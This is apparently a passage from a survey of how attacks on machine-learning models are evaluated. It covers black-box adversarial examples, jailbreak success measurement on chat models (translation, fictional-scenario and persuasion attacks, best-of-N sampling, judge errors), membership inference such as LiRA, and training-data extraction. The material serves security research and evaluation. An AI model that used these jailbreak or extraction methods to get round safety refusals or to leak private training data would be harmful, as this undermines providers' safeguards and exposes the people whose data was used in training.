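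When a model returns only a label, the attacker learns nothing from a change that leaves the label the same. Label-only attacks therefore often start from an image that the model already gives the wrong label the attacker wants, and move it towards the original image as long as the model keeps giving it that label.

In a transfer attack, the attacker alters the picture step by step against a substitute model, as PGD does, and doesn't query the target before sending the final version. The changes may come to exploit quirks of the substitute. In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, the one-step attack FGSM fooled its own substitute on 49.2% of pictures, while its iterative version, I-FGSM, did so on 99.6%. But FGSM had the higher average success rate across all models, including the substitute, at 30.3% against 27.7%. Without the substitute, the averages were 28.7% and 21.7%, so FGSM led by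 seven points on models the attacker had not seen.

Combined attacks use both substitutes and queries. The attacker might start a query-based search from a picture that already fools the substitutes, or use the target's answers to improve the substitutes.

### Giving every attack the same information

*Diversity can be Transferred* (2020) introduced a combined attack called ODS-RGF, which uses substitute models to choose promising directions for its queries. In a test of targeted attacks on 300 ImageNet images, it needed about half as many queries as Square Attack, a random search. However, Square Attack didn't have access to the four substitute models that ODS-RGF used.

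Suya and colleagues combined Square Attack with the same four substitute models in the simplest way they could. They made adversarial examples on the substitutes, tried them on the target, and ran Square Attack only on the images that failed to transfer.

| Attack | Substitutes | Success rate | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square Attack | None | 100% | 2,317 |
| ODS-RGF | Four | 97.7% | 1,242 |
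| Square Attack after a transfer attempt | Four | 100% | 117 |

The simple combination needed less than a tenth of the queries that ODS-RGF did. In the original paper, ODS-RGF also outperformed another method that used the same single substitute. So it does use substitutes better than some other methods, but its advantage over Square Attack isn't evidence of that. The figure of 117 probably also depends on how closely the substitutes resemble the target, since fewer examples would transfer between less similar models.

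An attack that uses more information should also have to beat attacks that use less, because an attacker can always ignore some of what the service returns. Suya and colleagues adapted Square Attack to services that return only the top class and its score. The adapted attack clearly beat the best existing attack designed for such services, but it mostly lost to SignFlip, which sees only the label. With 10,000 queries, the best label-only attack succeeded about 20% of the time, while attacks that saw every class's score succeeded almost always, so the top score is probably still useful and existing methods just don't exploit it well.

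Random noise is a useful control for images as well as tables. In an untargeted test, Square Attack fooled the target on about 35% of images with its first query, before it had received any feedback.

### Iterations, time and when to stop

Researchers usually compare transfer attacks after the same number of iterations, often 10 for untargeted attacks. This can be misleading because one attack's iterations can take much longer than another's, and a real attacker has no reason to stop at 10.

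Suya and colleagues ran targeted attacks on the network DenseNet201, first for 100 iterations and then for 30 minutes per batch of five pictures. MIDI-FGSM did slightly worse than SMI-FGSM after the same number of iterations but better in the same amount of time, because it was nearly twice as fast. Its success rate was under 20% at 40 iterations, the usual stopping point in that setting, and nearly 80% when it ran for long enough. Even that longer run took less time than 40 iterations of a third attack, Admix-FGSM.

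Time is an imperfect measure because it depends on the hardware and on how well the programmer wrote the code. Evaluators should run every attack on the same machine with nothing else running, as Suya and colleagues did, and also report the number of iterations. Wang and colleagues also ask researchers to report the computing resources that attacks use, although their benchmark fixes the number of iterations at 10 for untargeted attacks and 300 for targeted ones.

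The same problem affects query-based attacks. When Suya and colleagues compared two label-only attacks, BayesOpt did better with few queries, but RayS did much better for the same running time. An attacker who fears detection might choose BayesOpt, and one who can query freely might choose RayS.

Running a transfer attack for more iterations doesn't always make it more successful. Against a network trained to resist attacks, one attack's success rate peaked at about ten iterations, while its measured progress on the substitute models continued to the end. The attacker sees only the substitute models, which the attack fools almost immediately, and so can't tell when to stop. Reporting the peak success rate therefore assumes knowledge that the attacker lacks. It is fairer to choose the stopping rule before testing, using other images and other models.

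Easy tests can hide differences between attacks. When Suya and colleagues attacked standard models with a generous perturbation limit, nearly all the attacks succeeded almost every time. When they halved the limit to 8/255, some success rates fell below 60%, and against a hardened network the best and worst attacks were about 30 percentage points apart. With only 100 pictures, the standard error of a success rate can reach five points, so gaps of a few points between attacks may be due to chance. Djilani (2024) likewise found in *RobustBlack* that advanced attacks struggled against fairly simple hardened models, and argues that conclusions from weaker tests don't hold up.

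### Averaging queries when some attempts fail

Many papers average queries over successful attempts only, which makes an attack look more efficient if it fails on hard pictures. For example, two attacks might each be tested on ten pictures, with a cap of 10,000 queries per picture. Attack A fools the five easy pictures in 100 queries each and fails on the rest. Attack B does the same on the easy pictures but also fools four of the hard ones in 5,000 queries each. Attack B therefore averages about 2,278 queries per success and Attack A only 100, even though B fools every picture that A does and four more.

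| Invented example | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 50% | 90% |
| Average queries, successes only | 100 | 2,278 |
| Average queries, failures counted as 10,000 | 5,050 | 3,050 |

By the first average, which counts only successes, B seems to need about 23 times as many queries as A, although it matched A on every picture that A could fool. Li and colleagues say that averaging over successes "gives a false sense" of attacks with low success rates, and they report both averages. *Switching Transferable Gradient Directions for Query-Efficient Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2020) recalculates its averages with every failure counted as 10,000 queries, and notes that the median is then 10,000 for any attack that succeeds less than half the time.

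The choice of average affects the comparison with ODS-RGF. It failed on 2.3% of pictures in a test with a cap of 60,000 queries, and the paper's figures for low-success attacks are too small to include failures at the cap. Counting them would raise its average from 1,242 to

0.977 × 1,242 + 0.023 × 60,000 ≈ 2,600,

which is higher than Square Attack's 2,317. Seven failures out of 300 are enough to reverse the order.

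This second average also has a weakness, because it depends on the cap. If an attack fails after 60,000 queries, we know only that it would have needed more than 60,000. A curve of the success rate against the number of queries avoids this problem. Li and colleagues plot this curve and also report the area under it.

### What replaces the perturbation limit for text

Researchers can evaluate attacks on text classifiers much as they evaluate attacks on image classifiers. *A Strong Baseline for Query Efficient Attacks in a Black Box Setting* (2021) reports the success rate and query count, along with the share of words replaced and the increase in grammatical errors. These measures suit attacks such as one on a film-review classifier, where the altered review should still read like the original.

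Attackers often try to get a chat model to answer a request it would normally refuse, which researchers call a jailbreak. The new prompt doesn't have to look like the original, and there is no agreed measure of distance between prompts. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, define a jailbreak attack as a transformation of the prompt, with no limit on its size. Instead of setting a maximum distance, an evaluator can state what the attacker may change (the user's message, the developer's instructions or the sampling settings) and how many attempts they get.

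The starting set for a language model needs as much care as one for images. Instead of correctly classified pictures, it should contain requests that the model should refuse and does refuse. Chouldechova and colleagues examined 160 supposedly harmful requests from an earlier benchmark and found some that were harmless, including one for tips on using adult dating apps. Of ten requests in the political activities category, they judged that answering one would clearly break OpenAI's policy, answering two clearly would not, and seven were borderline. The benchmark had reported attack success rates above 80% for that category on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

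### Deciding whether an answer counts

A program can check whether a classifier's label has changed, but someone or something has to judge whether a chat model's answer does what the original request asked. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, compared three ways of judging. The simplest counts any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a success. The second uses a classifier trained on human preferences. The third asks a language model whether the answer is a refusal (r = 1 if so, 0 if not) and has it rate how specific (s) and convincing (c) the answer is, from 1 to 5. The score is then

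z = (1 − r)(s + c − 2) / 8,

and an answer counts as a success if z is above 0.5. An answer rated 4 for specificity and 3 for convincingness scores 0.625 and passes.

The study tested eight attacks on three small open models with 50 requests each. The table gives the averages for three of the attacks and for the unaltered requests.

| Type of attack | No refusal phrase | Trained classifier | Model as judge |
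|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| Fictional scenario | 66.0% | 0% | 37.3% |
| Persuasion | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| None (one attempt) | 12.7% | 1.3% | 8.0% |

Translation ranks first of the eight attacks by the first two methods and last by the third. When the researchers read 50 selected answers from one model to the translated requests, they found that in 31 the model only translated the request back into English, without refusing or helping. The trained classifier scores translation much higher than the model judge does and fictional scenarios much lower, so neither is consistently stricter. The individual answers have no human labels, so we can't tell how often each method is wrong.

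### Counting repeated attempts

Since a chat model's answers vary, an attacker can keep sending the same prompt until one attempt works. If each attempt has an independent chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^K.

If a prompt has a 2% chance of success per attempt, the chance that at least one of 100 independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. Counting any success in 100 attempts therefore makes the reported success rate more than 40 times as high without improving the prompt.

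The 87% also assumes that every request has the same 2% chance. An average of 2% can arise in other ways:

| Chance of success per attempt | Success rate, 1 attempt | Success rate, 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 2% for every request | 2% | 87% |
| 4% for half the requests, 0% for the rest | 2% | 49% |
| 100% for one request in fifty, 0% for the rest | 2% | 2% |

An evaluator therefore can't expect a reliable forecast from putting an average success rate into the formula. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) instead gives each request its own chance of success. It estimates the distribution of those chances from a few attempts per request, then uses it to predict the success rate for a larger number of attempts.

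Chouldechova and colleagues found the same effect in Llama 2 models. When they raised the temperature setting, which makes word choice more random, the success rate for a single attempt stayed at about 20% until the highest temperatures. But the share of requests that succeeded at least once in 49 attempts rose, because more requests had a small chance of success instead of almost none.

One published comparison gave one attack a success rate of 89% and another 31%. It has been criticised because the first attack had 392 answers per request to choose from, while the second had one. Even if each attempt had only a 1% chance of success, 392 independent attempts would produce at least one success about 98% of the time.

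A fair control is to give the unaltered request as many attempts as the attack. When Chouldechova and colleagues sent each unaltered request 50 times at a high temperature, 83% of requests succeeded at least once. In an earlier study, the best of 17 jailbreak methods had reached 88% on the same model, with about 50 attempts and a different judge. Nguyen and colleagues sent each unaltered request to a Llama 2 model 100 times at an ordinary temperature. The model judge counted 50% of requests as successes, compared with none after a single attempt, and one researcher who read the responses informally put the figure at about 42%.

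Rankings can change with the number of attempts too. In another test by Nguyen and colleagues, an attack that rewrites the request succeeded on 64% of requests with up to 25 answers for each, while the fictional scenario succeeded on 32% with one answer. When both could use up to five answers, the fictional scenario reached 66% and rewriting fell to 16%. Rewriting also went from five starting points to one, so the number of answers may not explain the whole reversal. Plotting success against the number of attempts, and stating the number of starting points, would give a clearer comparison.

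*The Great Pretender* (2026) measures how dependable an attack is by counting a request as a success only if all k attempts succeed. If an attack works 90% of the time, at least one of five independent attempts will almost certainly succeed, but all five will succeed only 59% of the time. A "success rate over five attempts" could mean either measure. The chance of at least one success is more useful to a provider worried about a single dangerous answer, while someone who needs the attack to work every time needs the chance that all five succeed.

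### Correcting for the judge's errors

Even a fairly good judge can badly overstate a low success rate. Suppose the true rate is 2%, the judge detects 90% of real successes, and it wrongly flags 5% of failures. It will report

0.90 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.98 = 0.067,

or 6.7%. Nearly three-quarters of the reported successes are false alarms, because failures are so much more common that 5% of them outnumber the real successes.

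An evaluator who knows the judge's error rates can undo this. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses the formula

corrected rate = (reported rate − false alarm rate) / (detection rate − false alarm rate),

which gives (0.067 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05) = 0.02, as it should. The evaluator estimates the two error rates from answers that people have labelled. The estimates have to be good, because if the false alarm rate were really 6%, the same 6.7% would correspond to a true rate of only 0.8%. With 200 harmless answers labelled, an estimate of 5% has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so it can't distinguish these cases.

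The correction is nearly useless when the judge is weak. According to *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026), it becomes unstable when its denominator is small. For a judge with 55% detection and 50% false alarms, the denominator is 0.05, so a one-percentage-point change in the reported rate moves the corrected rate by 20 points.

Repeated attempts raise the chance of a false alarm as well as the chance of a real success. If the judge wrongly flags 5% of harmless answers and its errors are independent, it has a 99.4% chance of flagging at least one of 100 harmless answers. Errors on similar answers probably aren't independent, so the real figure may be lower.

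*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) examined attacks on four open models. In one comparison, Best-of-N, an attack that makes up to 10,000 attempts per request, had the highest reported success rate but the lowest after correction for answers wrongly flagged as harmful. Human labelers reviewed 6,642 answers that an automated judge had flagged as harmful and agreed with the judge on only 1,437, or 22% (the paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless answers). On a balanced selection of these answers, four other judges did little better than chance.

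The judges may still be better than chance in general, because the selection left out every answer that the first judge had passed as harmless, including the plain refusals that are easiest to classify. The result applies to disputed answers, which determine whether a reported success is real. Adding more judges may not help, because the judges were sometimes almost unanimous and still wrong. The researchers recommend collecting several flagged answers per request instead of stopping at the first.

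A judge's errors can also vary between the models under attack. Chouldechova and colleagues describe two models on which an attack has a true success rate of 50%, and a judge that is 80% accurate on both. If the judge detects 76% of successes and wrongly flags 16% of failures on the first model, the measured success rate is 46%. If it detects 90% of successes and wrongly flags 30% of failures on the second, the measured rate is 60%. The second model looks less safe, although the two are equally vulnerable. Chouldechova and colleagues also cite a real case in which judges often mistook a safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, but rarely did so with other models. Evaluators should therefore have people label a sample of answers from every combination of model and attack, and report the judge's error rates for each. They should also avoid using the same judge to guide an attack and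 to score it, since the attack may then produce answers that fool that judge.

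## Measuring attacks that reveal training data

To measure membership inference, evaluators need an experiment in which they know whether each record was in the model's training data. Usually only the company that trained a model knows this. With other attacks, evaluators can check the output directly, by seeing whether a picture's label has changed or reading what a chat model wrote.

### A coin flip between members and non-members

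Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, describe the standard experiment as a game:

1. The challenger draws a training set from some distribution of records and trains the target model on it.
2. The challenger flips a coin. On heads, they pick a record from the training set (a member). On tails, they draw a new record from the same distribution that is not in the training set (a non-member).
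3. The attacker receives the record and its true label, and can query the target model and draw other records from the distribution.
4. The attacker guesses how the coin landed.

The game works only if members and non-members come from the same distribution. Then an attacker who never queries the model will be right half the time, and any better result must come from something the model reveals. If the member records were all older than the non-member records, an attacker could win by checking dates.

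Most attacks give each record a score and classify it as a member of the training set if the score passes a threshold. The simplest attack uses the target model's loss, which for a classifier is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct label. Training lowers the loss on members, so a low loss suggests membership.

### Why average success can mislead

Each threshold produces a true positive rate (the share of members the attack flags) and a false positive rate (the share of non-members it flags). A ROC curve plots one against the other for every threshold. The area under the curve, or AUC, is the chance that a random member scores higher than a random non-member, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect attack gives 1.

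A higher AUC doesn't always mean a more dangerous attack, as this invented example shows:

| | Scores of four members | Scores of four non-members | AUC | Members found with no false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack A | 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 | 0.95, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.75 | 0% |
| Attack B | 0.9, 0.8, 0.4, 0.3 | 0.7, 0.6, 0.5, 0.1 | 0.625 | 50% |

Attack A ranks the records better overall, but its most confident prediction is wrong. Attack B can identify two people without flagging anyone by mistake.

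False positives matter because members are usually rare among the people an attacker might test. Suppose an attacker tests 100,000 people, 1,000 of whom are in a lender's training data. An attack that finds 50% of members at a 5% false positive rate flags 500 members and 4,950 non-members, so about 9% of the people it flags are members. An attack that finds only 5% of members at a 0.01% false positive rate flags 50 members and about 10 non-members, so about 83% of the people it flags are members.

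Carlini and colleagues found the same problem in real attacks. They trained a classifier on half of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training pictures and ran the loss attack on it. The attack was correct for about 60% of pictures overall, but for only 48% of the 1% with the lowest loss, which it ranked as most likely to be members. It was always correct about the 1% with the highest loss, so it was good at recognising non-members. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, it found no members. An older attack by Long and colleagues had an accuracy of just 53.5%, yet found 2.2% of members at that rate.

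Carlini and colleagues recommend reporting the true positive rate at a low false positive rate, such as 0.1%, and plotting the full ROC curve on logarithmic axes so that its low end is visible.

### The likelihood-ratio attack

The loss attack applies one threshold to every record, although some records are much easier than others. A typical picture of a lorry may get a low loss whether or not the target trained on it, while an unusual one may get a low loss only if it did. Carlini and colleagues' own attack, LiRA (for "likelihood ratio attack"), allows for this by finding out how models normally behave on each picture:

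1. Train a number of shadow models, which imitate the target, on random samples of similar data. Half of them train on the picture in question and half do not.
2. Get the probability p that each shadow model gives to the correct label, and convert it to log-odds, φ = ln(p / (1 − p)). These values roughly follow a normal distribution, which the probabilities and losses do not.
3. Calculate the mean and variance of φ for the models that trained on the picture (μ_in and σ²_in) and for those that did not (μ_out and σ²_out).
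4. Query the target with the picture and convert its answer to log-odds, φ_obs.
5. Compare how well the two normal distributions explain that answer:

Λ = N(φ_obs; μ_in, σ²_in) / N(φ_obs; μ_out, σ²_out),

where N is the height of the normal curve at φ_obs. A large Λ suggests a member. In the invented example below, the target is equally confident about two pictures:

| | Unusual picture | Easy picture |
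|---|---|---|
| Log-odds from models that trained on it | Mean 6, standard deviation 1 | Mean 6.5, standard deviation 1 |
| Log-odds from models that did not | Mean 3, standard deviation 1.5 | Mean 6, standard deviation 1 |
| Target's probability for the correct label | 0.9975 | 0.9975 |
| Target's log-odds | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Λ | 11 | 0.9 |

The target model's confidence is good evidence that the unusual picture was in the training data and slight evidence that the easy picture was not. The loss attack would give both pictures the same score.

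At a false positive rate of 0.1%, LiRA found 8.4% of members on CIFAR-10 and 27.6% on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes. The best earlier attacks found 2.2% and 7.4%. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) reports that researchers still widely regard LiRA as the strongest black-box attack at very low false positive rates. The paper also found that LiRA's success closely follows the ratio of a model's loss on test data to its loss on training data. A developer can calculate this ratio without running an attack, but the ratio can't show which people are exposed.

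LiRA needs confidence scores, the true label, similar data and a good idea of how the developer trained the target. The full version also needs new shadow models whenever the attacker tests a new record. An offline version avoids this by using only models trained without the record and measuring how unusual the target's confidence would be among them. For the unusual picture above, only about 2% of those models would be as confident as the target. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the offline version's true positive rate was at most 20% lower than the full version's.

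All of this is fairly easy to test on image classifiers because the evaluator trains the target. They can shuffle a collection of pictures, train on half and keep the other half as non-members, so the two groups differ only by chance. If each picture is in half of the shadow models' training sets, the same shadow models can be used to test every picture. Carlini and colleagues used 256 shadow models for CIFAR-10, which take about 26 hours to train at six minutes each.

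The number of non-members limits the lowest false positive rate an evaluator can measure. With 25,000 non-members, a rate of 0.1% means that the attack wrongly identifies 25 pictures as members. The paper also gives results at 0.001%, which would be a quarter of a picture. The researchers repeated each attack ten times, but even the pooled results at that rate depend on two or three pictures.

### Blind baselines for language models

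Outsiders can't choose which texts a finished language model was trained on, and training another model for an experiment is expensive. Researchers have therefore often assembled the groups of members and non-members afterwards, from text that was probably in the training data and text that probably was not. WikiMIA, a popular test of this kind, uses Wikipedia pages about events from before 2017 as members and pages from after the start of 2023 as non-members.

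Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, tried to separate the two groups without querying any model. They trained a classifier on word counts from 80% of WikiMIA and tested it on the rest. It found 94.7% of members at a 5% false positive rate, while the best published attack, which did query a model, had found 43.2%. They repeated the exercise on other evaluation sets:

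| Evaluation set | Measure | Best published attack | Blind baseline | What the baseline used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA | True positives at 5% false positives | 43.2% | 94.7% | Word counts |
| BookMIA | AUC | 0.880 | 0.914 | Word counts |
| arXiv papers, all earlier months against one | True positives at 1% false positives | 5.9% | 10.6% | Years in citations |
| arXiv papers, one month against the next | True positives at 1% false positives | 2.5% | 2.7% | Rare words |
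| Gutenberg books | True positives at 1% false positives | 18.8% | 55.1% | Rare words and phrases |

The word-count classifier had an advantage because it learned from labelled members and non-members, which many attacks don't have. But a much simpler rule that needed no training also beat the published attack on WikiMIA. It classified a page as a member if every date on it was before 2023, and found 52.3% of members.

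Even a one-month gap between papers can show in their wording. Papers posted to arXiv in March 2023 were about 25 times as likely as February's to contain "GPT-4" or "iccvfinalcopy", a phrase from a conference template. OpenAI's release of GPT-4 and the conference's deadline were both in March. The blind baseline scored only 0.2 percentage points higher than the attack on that dataset, which is weak evidence that it really did better.

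These results show that the tests can't distinguish an attack that detects training from one that detects old text. The attacks may still have obtained some information from the models. Even an attack that beats a blind baseline may be detecting differences that the baseline missed, rather than training.

Newer evaluation sets have the same weakness. In *FiMMIA*, Emelyanov, Kudriashov and Fenogenova (2025) ran blind baselines on several text and image sets. On WikiMIA-24, an updated version of WikiMIA, their baseline had an AUC of 0.999, and the best reported attack had 0.998. On VL-MIA-Flickr, a set of photographs, the figures were 0.991 and 0.942. The best reported attack beat the baseline on some other sets, but the baseline still reached 0.849 on one of them, so the members and non-members in that set also came from visibly different sources.

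A single blind baseline can miss such a difference. Emelyanov and colleagues tested LAION-MI, a set of captioned pictures, with a baseline that used image features. It found only 1.1% of members at a 1% false positive rate, so they concluded that the dataset was mostly unaffected. Das and colleagues had earlier used the captions and found 8.9%, partly by searching for stray Russian letters. Evaluators should therefore try several kinds of blind baseline and cover every part of the record.

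### Why removing duplicates from one side fails

Matching members and non-members more closely after the fact may not help much. *Nob-MIAs* (2024) describes an algorithm that selects members and non-members that share similar amounts of text with other training data. The algorithm reduced the measured difference in overlap by 84%, but a classifier that never queried the model still distinguished the two groups with an AUC of 0.82, compared with 0.84 for randomly chosen samples.

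Some developers publish the actual random split between their training and held-out data. This avoids the problem of dates, but the held-out data can still repeat text from the training data. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) examined the Pile, a public training collection. On average, more than 30% of the short sequences (7-grams) in its held-out Wikipedia and arXiv samples also appeared in the training data. If a page in the training data quotes most of a held-out article, calling that article a "non-member" is misleading. The paper's evaluation suite, MIMIR, therefore removes held-out texts that overlap too much with the training data.

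That filter introduces a new difference between the groups, as Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *CheckMIABench*. Suppose a rare document appears twice in the collection. If both copies are in the training set, deduplication removes one. If both are in the held-out set, both remain, because the filter compares held-out texts only with the training data. If each set has one copy, the filter removes the held-out copy.

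Filtering out held-out files that closely match training files creates a difference that blind baselines can exploit. A standard software licence, for example, appears in so many files that some will almost certainly be in the training set. The filter then removes the matching held-out files, so the licence's wording becomes a sign of membership. Wang and colleagues cite a word-count classifier that reached an AUC of up to 0.86 on data filtered this way. The correct order is to remove duplicates from the whole collection and then split it at random, but this is impossible for a model already trained on a different split.

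### Splitting the data at a checkpoint

Wang and colleagues separated members from non-members more cleanly by attacking a model partway through training. The developers of Pythia, a family of open language models, removed duplicates from their data, shuffled it and published the order in which the models trained on it. They also released checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. At any checkpoint in the first pass through the data, the model has trained on everything earlier in the order and nothing later. The evaluator can therefore attack the checkpoint, using the earlier text as members and the later text as non-members. Because the data was shuffled, the two groups differ only by chance.

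The researchers used the checkpoint at step 97,000, more than 95% of the way through the first pass. They first ran blind baselines, training several classifiers on 4,000 texts from each group and testing them on another 1,000 from each. The AUCs were between 0.490 and 0.505, so there was no sign of a difference between the groups.

They then tested six published attacks on models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. One attack uses the loss. Another, Min-K%, averages the log probabilities of the tokens to which the model assigned the lowest probabilities, on the theory that a text from the training data should contain fewer very unlikely tokens. A third compares the loss with the text's compressed size. The six AUCs ranged from 0.487 to 0.513, with standard errors of about 0.013, and none was significantly above 0.5. The six attacks included Min-K%++, which had found 43.2% of members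 on WikiMIA.

The approach needs checkpoints, the training data and its exact order, which the developers of Llama and Qwen don't provide. *SoK: Membership Inference Attacks on LLMs are Rushing Nowhere* (Meeus, Shilov and colleagues, 2024) discusses other options. A developer can insert unique random sequences into the training data, or an evaluator can fine-tune an open model on a random half of a small dataset. Both tests are fair but narrower, because a model may not memorise inserted sequences the way it memorises ordinary prose, and fine-tuning reveals little about data from the original training. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) is a more recent benchmark that also aims to control for differences between the groups.

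### When a result depends on ten records

In CheckMIABench, an attack called MoPe found 2.5% of members at a 1% false positive rate against the 70-million-parameter model, while guessing would find 1%. The other 29 combinations of model and attack found between 0.6% and 1.6%.

The standard errors imply that each test used about 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members. A false positive rate of 1% then corresponds to ten non-members, and those ten determine the threshold. If an attack has no signal at all, the number of members above the threshold will average about ten, with a standard deviation of about

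√(2 × 10) ≈ 4.5.

The factor of two is there because the members and the threshold both vary by chance. MoPe found 25 members, more than three standard deviations above ten. But the distribution has a long upper tail, so guessing would do at least this well a little under 1% of the time.

This result is probably due to chance. It would be fairly strong evidence if the researchers had run only one test, but in 30 independent tests of useless attacks, the chance of at least one such result is about one in five. That figure is rough because the tests here share many of the same records. MoPe's AUC on the same model was 0.487, and its true positive rate on the larger models was 1.5% or less.

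With 100,000 records in each group instead of 1,000, a false positive rate of 1% would correspond to 1,000 non-members. The standard deviation of a useless attack's true positive rate would fall from about 0.45 percentage points to 0.045, so a true positive rate of 2.5% could not plausibly be due to chance. Evaluators should choose the number of non-members based on the false positive rate they want to report.

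### Four thousand reference models

Unlike LiRA, none of those six attacks trains models for comparison, so they may have failed because they were weak. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*. They trained more than 4,000 small language models on random samples of C4, a public collection of web text, and ran LiRA with 128 of these reference models per attack. Because the samples were random, blind guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

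| Parameters | Training | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | One pass, typical amount of data | 0.592 |
| 85 million | One pass, typical amount of data | 0.699 |
| 302 million | One pass, typical amount of data | 0.689 |
| 489 million | One pass, typical amount of data | 0.547 |
| 604 million | One pass, typical amount of data | 0.654 |
| 1,018 million | One pass, typical amount of data | 0.553 |
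| 44 million | One pass, typical amount of data | 0.620 |
| 44 million | Two passes over half as much data | 0.744 |
| 140 million | Ten passes | 0.797 |

LiRA clearly beats guessing, so language models reveal something about their training data. But its AUC stayed below 0.7 under typical conditions. More reference models would hardly have helped, since doubling the number from 128 to 256 raised the AUC by only 0.2%. The results also don't rise or fall consistently as models get larger, so it is hard to predict how the attack would perform on a commercial model hundreds of times larger.

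Repeating the data raised the AUC from 0.620 to 0.744 for the 44-million-parameter model, but Hayes and colleagues saw no significant improvement at low false positive rates between the first and second passes. Someone who looked only at the AUC would wrongly conclude that the second pass had made confident identification much easier.

LiRA's chance of correctly flagging a given member also varied, with a standard deviation of about 14 percentage points, when the researchers changed the random seed that determines the order of the training data. An evaluator who attacks only one target can learn roughly how many members are exposed but can't reliably tell which ones.

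Few outsiders could carry out this attack, because they would need to know the target's architecture and training procedure, have data like the developer's, and pay to train 128 similar models. Wu and Cao (2025), in *Membership Inference Attacks on Large-Scale Models*, add that the reference data should mostly not overlap with the target's training data, which is hard to ensure when that data is secret. The attack is more useful to a developer, who can run it on smaller versions of a model to estimate the best result a cheaper attack could achieve.

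Even a successful attack can produce many false positives. Of the 1,000 texts that LiRA scored as most likely to be members of one model's training set, 713 were members. Half of the texts in that experiment were members. If only one in 100 had been, about 2.4% of the texts the same attack identified at the same threshold would have been members.

### Would better measures fix the problem?

Baidoo and Diboo (2026) argue in *Stop using Conventional Metrics to Evaluate Membership Inference Attacks on LLMs* that accuracy and AUC are not enough to evaluate these attacks on language models. They want researchers to adopt a shared benchmark with several measures, separate results for different architectures, and protection against flaws in the data. They base this on a comparison of four earlier studies.

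They are right that an average can hide a dangerous attack or make a useless one look effective, as Carlini and colleagues showed for image classifiers. But they misdescribe one of the four studies they compare. They list the members and non-members in Hayes and colleagues' study as "post-hoc", meaning assembled afterwards, although the researchers assigned them at random before training. They also leave out the true positive rates that Hayes and colleagues reported at fixed false positive rates.

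The blind baseline exposed the flaw in WikiMIA. Changing the measure would not have, because the published attack's impressive-looking 43.2% was already a true positive rate at a fixed, fairly low false positive rate. *Excess Separability* (2026) likewise attributes most of the reported success on language models to how researchers built the two groups. A fair split and a blind baseline should therefore come before the choice of measure.

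### Extracting text word for word

A language model may also output passages from its training data. To test this, evaluators usually give the model the beginning of a training passage, such as the first 50 tokens, and check whether it continues with the next 50. The simplest version uses greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most probable token, so each passage gets a single yes-or-no result.

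*Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (2024) found that this often seriously underestimates what an attacker could extract, because an attacker can sample many answers. If the chance of producing the passage in one attempt is p_z, the number of attempts needed for a probability p of at least one success is

n = ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − p_z).

Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.95 to each of 49 tokens in a 50-token passage and 0.4 to the other one, where a different token is slightly more likely. Greedy decoding will therefore never produce the passage. With ordinary sampling, p_z = 0.95⁴⁹ × 0.4 ≈ 0.032, so an attacker has a 90% chance of extracting it within 70 attempts.

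The sampling settings affect the result as well. Many services let the customer choose k, so that the model considers only the k most probable tokens. With k = 40, a passage that contains one token ranked 41st can never come out, however often the attacker tries. *Beyond Indistinguishability* avoids choosing one setting by calculating an upper limit for all of them. If the correct token ranks r-th, there are r − 1 other tokens at least as probable, so its own chance can't exceed 1/r under any choice of k or temperature. Multiplying these limits gives

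p_z ≤ 1/r₁ × 1/r₂ × … × 1/r_l

for a passage of l tokens. If 48 of 50 tokens rank first, one ranks second and one fourth, the limit is 1/8, so the attacker needs at least eight attempts on average.

The paper uses this limit to define a standard of protection. A service is (l, b)-inextractable if an attacker would need at least 2^b queries on average to obtain any given protected passage of l tokens. The passage above gives b = 3, and b = 0 if greedy decoding can produce even one protected passage. The standard is weaker against an attacker who would accept any protected passage. With a million protected passages and b = 30, a single query could have up to about a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing one of them.

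This is a worst case, because the imagined attacker adjusts the settings for each token and knows the correct answer. It may greatly overstate the risk from a real service. According to the same paper, the GPT-5 API gives customers neither token probabilities nor control over sampling. The experiments used open models, so they don't show how much text anyone could extract from a commercial one.

Exact matching can miss near copies. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) counted these too, in tests on emails from the company Enron. For many emails that a model had memorised well but imperfectly, this raised the estimated risk by a factor of two to ten. Emails that could be extracted only as near copies made up 45% of the extractable emails for the smallest of four models and 22% for the largest.

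Membership inference and training-data extraction are different risks, though developers sometimes treat a failed membership attack as evidence that a model won't reproduce its training data. Membership inference depends on how much training on a passage raised the probability the model assigns to it, while extraction depends on how high that probability is. The figures below are invented.

| Chance of producing the passage | Without training on it | After training on it | Membership | Extraction |
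|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard legal notice | 0.45 | 0.50 | Hard to infer | Easy |
| Unusual private letter | 10⁻¹⁵ | 10⁻⁹ | Easy to infer | Practically impossible |

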